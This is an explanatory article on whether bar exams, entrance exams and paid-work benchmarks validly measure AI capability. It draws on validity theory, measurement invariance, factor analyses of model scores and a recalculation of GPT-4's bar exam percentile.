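# Professional exams and paid work as tests of AI capability: what they measure and where they fail

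## What a proxy task is and what makes a test valid

Researchers and companies often test AI systems on tasks that people study for, need a licence for or do for pay, such as bar exams, medical exams, office assignments and freelance projects. They then treat the score as evidence of something broader than the task. Suppose a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, passes the bar exam, which law graduates in most US states must pass before they can practise. A partner at a law firm concludes that the model can do a junior lawyer's research. The partner may be right, but each exam question supplied the facts needed to answer it, and the exam did not test whether the model could find the current statute, ask a client what had happened, or notice that a later ruling had overturned a case.

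The bar exam serves here as a *proxy task*, a task that stands in for something broader that nobody can measure directly, such as general ability or fitness for a job. A test's *construct* is the ability or quality it is meant to measure, which for the partner might be skill at legal research, or legal reasoning in general. The *criterion* is the real outcome that the score should predict, in this case memos that the firm can rely on. A model can have the construct without meeting the criterion, or the reverse. It might reason well about law but write bad memos because it has no access to a legal database, or it might write good memos without anything that a psychologist would call legal reasoning.

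### From the employment test to paid work

For decades the best-known test of machine intelligence was Alan Turing's, in which a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed replacing it with an "employment test". In the passage reproduced by the Foresight Institute, AI programs pass if they can do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the share of those jobs they do acceptably measures their progress. Nilsson expected colleagues to call this far too difficult, and replied that humans do all of those things. His 2008 lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, drew on a list of more than 1,500 jobs and gave examples such as paralegal, financial examiner, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor.

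The employment test hardly needs a theory of validity, because it directly measures whether a system can do the job. But it is impractical, since no research group could put one system to work as both a paralegal and a roofer's helper and judge the results. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, from the same issue of *AI Magazine*, pointed out that critics of Turing's test were, paradoxically, asking for even broader and harder tests. Exams were easier to use because other people had already written them and human scores were available for comparison.

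Noriko Arai, a mathematician at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, took that route in 2011 with the Todai Robot project, an attempt to get a program into the University of Tokyo ("Todai"). According to The Japan Times (2014), Arai wanted to find out whether machines would do most of the jobs that people do now, and thought that nobody could design policy on education or labour without knowing. *The impact of A.I. on education* (Arai and Matsuzaki, 2014) describes the exam's two parts, a national multiple-choice test and a written test. Fujitsu (2013), whose laboratory worked on the mathematics, said the project aimed to score high marks on the national test by 2016 and meet the university's admission standard by 2021. The team dropped the goal of admission in November 2016. The Japan Times (2016) reported that the program's results had barely changed in a year, and that Arai blamed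 questions requiring "the ability to grasp meaning in a broad spectrum."

Ten years later, that obstacle is gone, at least for exams of this kind. Jung (2026), in *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, gave several chatbots the English reading and mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 74 correctly, in an estimated five minutes or less. The free version of ChatGPT got every English question right but only 32 of the 46 in mathematics. The chatbots had different settings and tools, so the scores can't be used to rank them. Arai's question was about jobs, and answering it from either the failure in Tokyo or the perfect score in Seoul would take much more argument.

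Aristo, a system from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, was tested on the science exams that New York State sets for schoolchildren. In 2016 the best AI system had scored 59.3% on an eighth-grade exam. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) reported 91.6% for Aristo. That figure covers only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, roughly a quarter of the eighth-grade questions. When the researchers doubled the number of answer options and chose the new wrong ones to fool the system, its score fell by about 10%. They also warned that Aristo probably did not answer questions as a person would, so its score might not reflect the skills that the same score would in a child.

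Professional exams followed in 2023, when OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam. From 2025 researchers turned to paid work itself, using set office tasks in OpenAI's GDPval and freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The field has been moving back towards Nilsson's criterion, though each of these tests still uses a sample to stand in for a job.

### Kinds of evidence

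Whether the bar exam is a valid test for an AI system depends on what the score is supposed to show. Most testing specialists now work from the view in Kane (1990), *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, that validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a score, never to the test alone. Kane's example was a college that uses an algebra test to place new students in either calculus or a remedial course. The college assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the right algebra and that the pass mark is in the right place. It also assumes, usually without saying so, that the remedial course works. If that course teaches nothing, even a perfectly accurate algebra test gives the college no good reason to send anyone there.

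Psychologists distinguish between kinds of evidence that can support such a reading, and *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies these distinctions to language models. *Content* evidence shows how much of the job a test covers. For the bar exam, gathering it would mean listing what new lawyers do and checking which parts the questions leave out, such as interviewing a client. *Ecological* evidence shows how closely a test resembles the real setting. An office task that arrives as a vague email with three inconsistent spreadsheets is closer to office life than one that states every fact in a single paragraph.

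*Criterion* evidence compares scores with the outcome that matters, such as whether supervising lawyers find fewer errors in memos written by models with higher bar scores. *Predictive* evidence compares today's scores with later outcomes, such as errors in the next six months of work. *Convergent* evidence is agreement with other tests of the same ability, as when the models that do best on bar essays also do best on law school exams. It is usually paired with *discriminant* evidence, which shows that scores don't vary with things that should be irrelevant, such as essay length. *Face* validity means only that a test looks right. Licensing exams have high face validity, which probably explains much of their appeal in headlines.

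### Kane's chain

Kane treats the steps from a test to a decision as a chain of inferences. The version now in common use, which *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* sets out for medical educators, has four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation, and implications or decision.

**Scoring** is the inference from a performance to a score. The model writes an essay and a grader turns it into a number, and the inference fails if the grader gives credit for the wrong thing. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give an example from ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). A program gets five guesses per picture. For a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", it earns full marks for guessing that breed plus "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan", and no marks for a list with the standard and giant schnauzers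 but not the miniature. None of the five kinds of evidence above tests this inference directly. Testing it requires evidence about the marking, and *Validation of educational assessments* lists the wording of questions, the choice of scoring options and the selection and training of raters.

**Generalisation** is the inference from a score to performance on similar tasks, meaning other questions of the same type, on another day, with another grader. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify it. The test questions must be independent of the model, so that it has not trained on them; they must be a random sample from one population of questions; and there must be enough of them. Content evidence helps assess this link by showing what population the questions represent. Fresh questions also help test it. Clark and colleagues ran Aristo on eighth-grade exams from 2017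 to 2019, which had not existed when the project began, and it averaged 93.3%. When other researchers rebuilt ImageNet from new pictures by the original method, programs did 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. The old scores were therefore reliable for ranking the programs but not for estimating their error rates.

**Extrapolation** is the inference from performance on test-like tasks to performance in real work, and it is the law partner's biggest step. Ecological, convergent, criterion and predictive evidence can all support it, but they differ greatly in strength. Ecological evidence shows only that the test resembles the work. Convergent evidence can mislead when two tests share a fault. For example, if the bar exam and the law school exam both supply all the relevant facts, their agreement is no evidence that a model can find facts. Only criterion and predictive evidence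 involve looking at the work itself. Kane admits that no sharp line separates extrapolation from generalisation, since hardly any test draws its questions at random from the situations that people care about.

**Decision** is the step from expected performance to an action, such as letting the model draft memos for clients, and it involves value judgments. Freiesleben and Zezulka require that the decision rule reflect the real costs and benefits, treat groups fairly and not damage the wider system. The firm can get an error rate from predictive evidence, but not what an error costs or what the alternative is. For that, it would need to compare outcomes with and without lawyers using the model.

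"A chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link," Kane wrote in 2013. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a quality-adjusted price index for AI services and checks the benchmark scores behind it against Kane's four links. The scoring link failed because six of the nine benchmarks that could be checked behaved differently for models from different release years, a pattern consistent with *contamination*, the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in a model's training data. The generalisation link remained unproven. The extrapolation link held because estimated capability rose with release date across 757 models (a rank correlation of 0.88) and agreed with two outside measures. The release-date evidence is somewhat doubtful, since contamination that grew over the years could also raise the estimates.

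### Links that do not meet

Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that people often draw conclusions by combining separate studies that leave steps between them untested. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the examiner supplies the source texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a research product. Together, these figures do not show that the final memos can be trusted, because the exam did not test searching and the lawyers checked only for invented citations. If the product fails to find the controlling case on 20% of requests, a fifth of the memos will be defective even though both figures are true.

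Something close to this has happened with legal research tools. Vendors advertised them as free of hallucination (false or invented content) because the tools draw on real legal databases. Reynolds cites a later evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, who found that tools from both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

The joint can fail even when two studies cover the same systems and the same requests. Let $B$ be a system's benchmark score, $D$ the state of its draft and $Z$ the state of the memo after a lawyer's review. To predict the final memo from the score, the firm needs

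$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_d P(Z \mid D=d, B)\,P(D=d \mid B).$$

One study may supply $P(D \mid B)$, how often systems with a given score produce defective drafts. Another may supply $P(Z \mid D)$, how often defects survive review. But the formula requires $P(Z \mid D, B)$, how often defects survive review *in drafts from systems with that score*. The firm can safely use $P(Z \mid D)$ instead if, among defective drafts, the system's score makes no difference to whether the defects survive review. But Reynolds suggests that high-scoring systems may make more fluent mistakes, which reviewers are more inclined to believe. An average catch rate would then underestimate how often defects survive review in drafts from the systems that did best on the exam.

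A firm can also avoid the chain by testing the product on a sample of its own research requests. The product drafts the memos, the firm's lawyers review them, and the firm counts the defects in the finished versions. The results would justify a decision about using this product in this office. They would not show whether the model has legal reasoning ability, but the firm may not need to know that.

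Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, objects that Kane's approach has little to offer on what an abstract construct such as reasoning is. This matters to anyone who reads an exam score as a sign of general intelligence. The proposed remedy comes from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who in 1955 asked researchers to state how a construct should relate to other abilities and to observable behaviour. Test designers would draw up this network of relations before writing the questions. Otherwise they risk leaving out whole parts of the ability, a fault psychologists call construct underrepresentation. The objection seems right for claims about general ability, where there is no work product, such as a memo, to inspect, but it has less force against claims about a particular job.

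### How benchmark makers handle validity

Bean and colleagues examined how well makers of language model benchmarks attend to all this. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 to 2,189. A small OpenAI model then screened out all but 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each paper, a reviewer used a codebook to record what the benchmark was meant to measure, where its tasks came from, how it was scored and what its makers claimed. In a sample of 46 papers, two reviews of the same paper agreed only moderately, so small differences between the shares below mean little. The agreement score was 0.52 after correction for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

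| Feature of the benchmark | Share of the 445 | Where it bears |
|---|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% | Construct |
| Scores only by exact match with a reference answer | 40.7% | Scoring |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% | Generalisation |
| Takes its tasks only from data that was easy to get | 12.3% | Generalisation |
| Uses only artificial tasks | 28.5% | Extrapolation |
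| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% | Extrapolation |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% | Whole chain |

Experts dispute roughly half of the definitions. Human exams or other existing sources supplied tasks for 38.2% of the benchmarks. Support for extrapolation looks even weaker in the detailed counts. Bean and colleagues report that 31.2% of papers compared their results with a more realistic setting, but most of these counted because the reviewer judged the benchmark itself realistic. Only 23 entries in the codebook record an actual comparison, which for a medical exam would mean comparing scores with help given to doctors in practice. Overclaiming in the ordinary sense was rare. Reviewers found the claims consistent with the paper's own definition in 435 cases and inconsistent in 18. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without conference review,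 and it ends before the paid-work tests of 2025.

The eight recommendations follow the same order, from construct to claim. Benchmark makers should define what they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, and choose tasks that represent the whole range. They should acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, and use statistics to compare models. They should then study the errors and argue openly for the benchmark's validity. The example given for choosing tasks is the AIME, an American mathematics competition. It forbids calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with, and a model's score is a poor guide to how well it handles large numbers.

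Bean and colleagues also apply their checklist to GSM8K, a widely used set of arithmetic word problems. They judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, though contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are less satisfied with its makers' use of the same scores as a measure of "logical reasoning", because the problems also require reading comprehension and nobody has measured how much each skill contributes.

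## Why a test that works for people may not work for a machine

Most people who sit a US bar exam have spent three years in law school, and many have worked under supervision in a legal clinic or a summer job. They also have abilities that examiners never think to check, such as remembering what a client said a few days earlier. The exam adds evidence that they have the minimum legal knowledge the state requires. Medical licensing exams play a similar role, since new doctors also spend years treating patients under supervision. When a language model passes the bar exam, the result is evidence of the same legal knowledge, but a law partner can't assume that the model also has the experience and everyday abilities of a human candidate.

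### How well tests predict work

Psychologists who study hiring have long measured how well test scores predict job performance. They report a correlation, which is 0 if the score doesn't help predict performance and 1 if it predicts it perfectly. Many relied on a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues recalculated its figures and concluded that they were considerably too high.

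| Type of test | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Value exceeded in about 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General cognitive ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

Much of the drop comes from a change in how researchers apply one statistical correction. A firm that hires only high scorers never sees how low scorers would have done, so the correlation between test scores and job performance among its employees understates the correlation among applicants. Researchers adjust for this by raising the figure. The follow-up paper *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that earlier summaries based the size of the adjustment on studies of applicants but applied it to every study. About 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, whom employers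 had chosen mostly on other grounds, and the adjustment was far too large for those studies. Newer data have since lowered the figure for cognitive ability to 0.23. Other personnel psychologists object that leaving most studies unadjusted makes the figures too low, and that the new figure for cognitive ability does not account for job complexity.

Even the strongest of these correlations allows large errors in predicting job performance. Suppose a candidate scores higher than 84% of the others on a job knowledge test. With a correlation of 0.40, the best guess is that the candidate will do the job better than about two thirds of them. Tests tied to a particular job predicted performance better on average than tests of general traits, which is some support for testing AI systems on real work. These figures come from hiring, so they are only a rough guide to what a licensing exam predicts.

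### Shared causes

A written test can predict how well people do work that it barely resembles, because the same traits affect both. Someone who has learned enough contract law to pass has probably read carefully and studied for years, and those habits also help in legal practice. A model can learn the law from text without years of careful study. It may well have the other abilities a junior lawyer needs, but its exam score is weak evidence that it does.

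In an invented example, 1,000 law graduates and 1,000 AI models sit the same exam with the same pass mark, and exactly half of each group can do a junior lawyer's research. The graduates who can't do it usually fail the exam, because whatever holds them back in the office also held them back in their studies. But the models that can't do it usually pass, because they are weak at finding facts, which the exam supplies.

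| Invented figures | Graduates | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Able to do the job, and pass | 450 of 500 | 495 of 500 |
| Unable to do the job, but pass | 100 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Share able, before the exam | 50% | 50% |
| Share able, among those who pass | 82% | 52% |
| Share able, among those who fail | 11% | 9% |

A pass raises the partner's confidence in a graduate from 50% to 82%, and in a model from 50% to 52%. Bayes' rule shows where the difference comes from:

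$$\frac{P(\text{able}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{unable}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{able})}{P(\text{unable})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{able})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{unable})}$$

The last fraction is 0.90/0.20, or 4.5, for graduates and 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, for models. A fail is still informative about both. The partner can use it to rule out a model that doesn't know the law, which may be the most useful thing an exam can do for a firm choosing software. Raising the pass mark would help only if the able models scored higher than the others.

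### Measurement invariance

In the example, the exam lacks what psychologists call *measurement invariance*. A test has this property if its questions measure the same thing in different groups, such as speakers of two languages. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) argues that without checking it first, nobody can interpret a model's score as equivalent to a person's. A common statistical model writes the score on question $i$ as

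$$X_i = \nu_i + \lambda_i W + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $W$ is the hidden ability, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the score on question $i$ depends on it, $\nu_i$ is a baseline and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Full invariance requires the same baselines, the same $\lambda_i$ and the same amount of noise in both groups. A weaker version, metric invariance, requires only the same $\lambda_i$. If the bar exam's baselines were higher for models, perhaps because they had memorised more statutes, a model would outscore a lawyer of equal skill. If $\lambda_i$ were near zero for models, their scores would hardly depend on legal skill.

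Researchers have checked for invariance with personality questionnaires. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) reports values of $\lambda$ for models that differ substantially from those for people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarizes a study in which Dorner and colleagues gave three models a standard questionnaire. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not group into the five traits that the questionnaire measures in people. The answers could still pass a routine check of internal consistency. Exams differ from questionnaires, but passing the same check would be no better evidence that a model's exam score means what a person's does.

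People and models can also find different questions hard. *Field-testing items using artificial intelligence* (2023) randomly weakened an early language model, RoBERTa, to make its mistakes more human-like. Statistics such as each question's difficulty, when calculated from the model's answers, still correlated only 0.39 to 0.47 with those calculated from people's answers. People's total scores came out almost the same whichever statistics were used, so total scores can agree even when the statistics for single questions differ a lot.

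The mismatch is much larger between whole benchmarks. In *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab (2026) tried to place people and models on one scale and found that the data did not fit. Most people solve abstract visual puzzles almost perfectly but do little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models showed the opposite pattern, so a single scale would have to rate the puzzles as both easier and harder than the science questions.

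The researchers therefore fitted four scales. By the end of August 2026, models had passed every human group in scientific knowledge, including committees of experts, but experts still led on abstract puzzles. The researchers expected models to match a single expert on the puzzles by spring 2027. They also doubted that the science scores showed that models could do science. On one chemistry test, people with doctorates in chemistry got only 43%, while the best model got 81%. A person with that score would be an extraordinary chemist, but a model may reach it through wide recall. The estimates are fragile, because the researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, and four of their ten runs placed the human groups differently.

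Exam scores can still be used to compare models with each other. Models with higher bar exam scores may write better memos, even if only those near the top write memos that a firm could use. A partner could then choose between models by their exam scores, but the human pass mark would not show which models were good enough. Whether exam scores can rank models for other work depends on how closely models' scores on different tasks are correlated.

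### One factor or several

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general ability, *g*, to explain it. Researchers look for such patterns with *factor analysis*, which uses the correlations between tests to infer a few hidden variables that could produce them. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, without separating out the variation specific to each test. In people, the largest component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

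In language models the share is often higher. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts it at 65.6% across 591 models and 12 tests, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts it at 75% across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Krakauer found 90%, but only 19 models had scores on all five benchmarks. An earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three factors instead: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. However, it had only 29 models for 34 tasks, and its statistical fit was poor. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements to changing populations of models and to sets of benchmarks that are too narrow.

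A population of models is also an odd thing to study in this way. Krakauer points out that developers build each model to improve on the last, train them on overlapping text and work to raise scores on known benchmarks. Later models therefore score higher than earlier ones on tests of all kinds, which pushes the correlations up whether or not the models have any common ability. When Krakauer split the models by period, the largest component's share peaked at 92% in 2023 and early 2024. It fell to 64% after developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Only four models in that last period had complete scores, so the evidence for this fall is weak.

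The most thorough challenge to the general factor is *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025). Kearns suspected that the factor was largely a stand-in for model size. Bigger models, meaning those with more adjustable values (parameters), tend to do better on most tests. Kearns took the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark with tasks such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size.

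A standard factor analysis of the same scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the subtasks shared. Kearns then replaced the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, which suits scores that can't go below chance or above 100%, and let model size influence the factors directly. With both changes, the dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The smallest covered tasks with many steps and appeared mostly in the largest models. Kearns concluded that the general factor was illusory.

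The results don't fully support that conclusion. When Kearns used the curve but left size out, the shares were almost identical, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve must be the main reason the factor broke up. Adding size did give a better balance of fit and simplicity. When Kearns used the new factors to predict scores on a subtask left out of the analysis, they beat a method based on principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, a difference well within chance. If larger models are better at nearly everything, size is a cause of their general ability, so a correlation with size can't show that the ability is an illusion.

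*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) kept the general factor in its analysis of more than 4,000 models from the same public leaderboard, using six benchmarks. It let each question depend on that factor and on one specific to the question's benchmark. The general factor rose steadily with model size, even after the researchers allowed for who had submitted a model and how its makers had tuned it. The factors specific to two reasoning benchmarks, GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard, hardly rose. Progress on those benchmarks therefore came mostly from whatever lifts all the scores, so it is weak evidence of better reasoning in particular. The researchers also shuffled the questions at random between benchmarks, and their more flexible statistical models still fitted well. The benchmarks thus have plenty of what test theory calls convergent evidence, that related measures agree, but not much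 discriminant evidence, that measures of different abilities can be told apart.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses these correlations to combine 59 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers 264 models. The benchmarks, listed in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, range from old multiple-choice tests to GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Most models have been tested on only some of them, so the method depends on overlaps. If models A and B have both been tested on one benchmark, and B and C on another, then A and C can be compared through B.

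Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which comes from educational testing:

$$\text{performance}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability (its index value), $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates models. Epoch AI first rescales each benchmark so that random guessing scores zero, and corrects for known errors in the questions. A computer then estimates all three values from the scores alone, without using release dates or model sizes.

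When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an index value of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty, so its expected score is 59% on WeirdML ($1/(1+e^{-0.08\times4.6}) \approx 0.59$) and 72% on ARC-AGI. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so an index value describes a model's position relative to other models and to benchmarks.

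The formula assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who developed the method, write in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that this "is of course not the case" and that they chose it for simplicity. They checked the method by comparing predicted scores with real ones. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained about 81% of the variation on average. They also compared capability with time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizon, while individual benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%.

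The prediction errors were systematic. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that required looking at images. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found the same pattern using principal component analysis. The largest component explained about half the variation. The second was only borderline significant, but it favoured long computer tasks over vision and advanced mathematics, and the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models.

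The same article describes two worlds that would produce a large general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers pay for separate work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The difference matters a lot to the law partner, because in a contingent world no developer may have worked on the firm's kind of memo.

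The Claude pattern is slight evidence for the contingent world, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) adds a little more. It found that progress had sped up on three measures centred on mathematics and programming, where developers had concentrated their efforts. It found no speed-up on a fourth measure, based on WeirdML, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on. However, the data from before the reasoning models covered only about a year.

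### Networks of correlations and arguments for a use

Psychologists disagree about whether correlations of this kind can establish what a test measures. Cronbach and Meehl's account, which Freiesleben prefers for language models, treats them as the main evidence. On this account, a reasoning test is valid if its scores relate to memory, knowledge and other abilities as a theory connecting those abilities predicts. Kane's account evaluates a particular use of the scores, so it doesn't require such a theory to support a claim about how well a model will write a firm's memos.

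Freiesleben argues for the network partly on practical grounds, since a researcher can run one model on any number of benchmarks, whereas psychologists struggle to get the same people to sit dozens of tests. The proposed starting point for the network is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human abilities with *g* at the top. Using it keeps "reasoning" close to its ordinary meaning. But the theory describes people, and Freiesleben accepts that reasoning may occupy a different place among a model's abilities. Some evidence already suggests a poor match. Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac tried to sort their 12 tests into the theory's categories and could not get an acceptable fit.

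Critics of the use-based account say it makes validity too broad. Once the consequences of using a score are part of the argument, it is hard to say when anyone has shown what the test measures. Kane himself accepted that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a supporting network, so the two accounts conflict less than their supporters sometimes suggest.

The psychologist Denny Borsboom takes a stricter view than either. He holds that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. This view best fits the question about deep and contingent worlds, since the two would produce nearly the same correlations and differ only in their causes. It is also the hardest to satisfy for language models, because researchers who study their internal workings have mostly traced narrow behaviours, such as addition, and nothing as broad as reasoning.

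A model's score on one test seems to be some evidence of its likely rank on a test in another field, whatever the reason the scores are correlated. Correlations between Epoch AI's benchmarks are nearly as high across subjects as within them, with a median of 0.68 between categories such as mathematics and coding and 0.79 within a category. That is enough to justify treating a model's scores on many tests as a rough sign of how it compares with other models. It doesn't show that a model has the abilities of a person with the same exam score, because the data don't include people.

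How much the reply helps the law partner depends on which models the firm is choosing between. Epoch AI warns that correlations are higher when the models span many years, since almost any test will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one. A correlation across all models therefore overstates how well scores separate the few that a firm would consider buying, which is the same range problem that hiring psychologists face. Hardy and colleagues found the same weakness at the top of the leaderboard. When they re-ranked it by the general factor alone, the overall order changed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but just one model from the original top 1% remained in the top 1%.

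## Professional exams given to language models

In December 2022 Daniel Martin Katz, a professor at Chicago-Kent College of Law, reported that GPT-3.5, a close relative of the model behind the first ChatGPT, had failed the multiple-choice part of the bar exam. According to the college's *Just the Beginning*, Katz thought it quite possible that a language model would pass that part within 18 months. Less than four months later, on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI launched GPT-4, *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2023) reported that the new model had passed the whole exam.

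The Uniform Bar Exam, which most US states use, has two halves worth 200 points each. One is a six-hour test of 200 multiple-choice questions. The other consists of six essays and two practical tasks, in which candidates receive a file of legal materials and write using only those materials. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half, for a total of 298, above the most common pass mark of 270. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* gave the total as 297, above even Arizona's high pass mark of 273. OpenAI announced a score "around the top 10% of test takers", and newspapers and law professors repeated the phrase.

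### GPT-4's percentile

A percentile is the share of a group, the *reference population*, that scored lower. OpenAI did not say which group it used. Its technical report gave sources for the percentiles on other exams but none for the bar exam, and the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, publishes no percentiles. Katz and colleagues mentioned the 90th percentile only in a footnote, which credited a chart "generally available online". Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the chart and worked out how GPT-4 compared with four groups.

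The best-known percentile charts online came from Illinois, which until 2019 set its own, similar exam and published separate charts for February and July. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In February 2021, for example, Illinois had 426 repeat takers and 284 first-time takers. The median score is about 264 on the February chart and about 282 on the July chart, so a score of 298 ranks much higher in February.

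On the July chart GPT-4 drops to about the 68th percentile. Even the July group includes repeat takers, about 23% nationally, who average 16 points less than first-time takers on the multiple-choice half. No published chart leaves them out, so Martínez had to estimate one. Official data put the average first-time score at 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, and the examiners scale the written half to match, which gives an average total $\mu$ of 287.6. Martínez assumed that the totals follow a bell curve and calculated its spread, the standard deviation $\sigma$, from New York's pass mark $x$ and the share of first-time takers who fail there:

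$$\sigma = \frac{x-\mu}{z}$$

Here $z$ is the point on a standard bell curve below which that share of people fall. The results imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is then 0.3 standard deviations above the average, higher than 62% of first-time takers.

The last group is first-time takers who passed. On the same curve, 31 of every 100 first-time takers score below 270 and fail, and 62 score below GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore outscores 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45%.

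| Reference population | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers (Illinois) | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers (Illinois) | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

In the abstract of Martínez's paper, the bottom left figure is 48th, which is the value in the paper's tables for a score of 300. The 15th percentile for the written half is probably a little low, because it was calculated as if everyone who scored under 135 on that half failed the exam. Some of them passed by making up the points on multiple choice.

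GPT-4's score is the same in every row, so which row to use depends on the claim being checked. If "top 10%" is taken to mean that GPT-4 knew more law than nine out of ten lawyers, the bottom row is the right one, because only people who pass become lawyers. But a percentile among those who passed is a poor measure of who is the better lawyer. States require only a pass, so candidates have little reason to aim much higher than the pass mark. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported that the original researchers rejected the recalculation.

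### Grading and prompting

GPT-4's written score is less certain than its multiple-choice score. When a state marks the essays, trained graders follow a detailed guide for each question. They first mark the same 30 anonymous practice essays to check that they agree on what deserves a 5 out of 6. Katz and colleagues, who were lawyers but not trained bar graders, marked GPT-4's essays themselves and reported using no marking guide. Their average mark was 4.2 out of 6. They compared the essays with "representative good answers" from Maryland, whose examiners describe these as neither average nor necessarily perfect, so it is unclear what mark an equally good essay should get. They also knew at first which essays were GPT-4's, but later gave blinded samples to independent lawyers, who awarded the same marks or higher.

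Martínez calculates that GPT-4 would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time takers on the written half if its true score there were nine points lower. It would still pass the exam comfortably.

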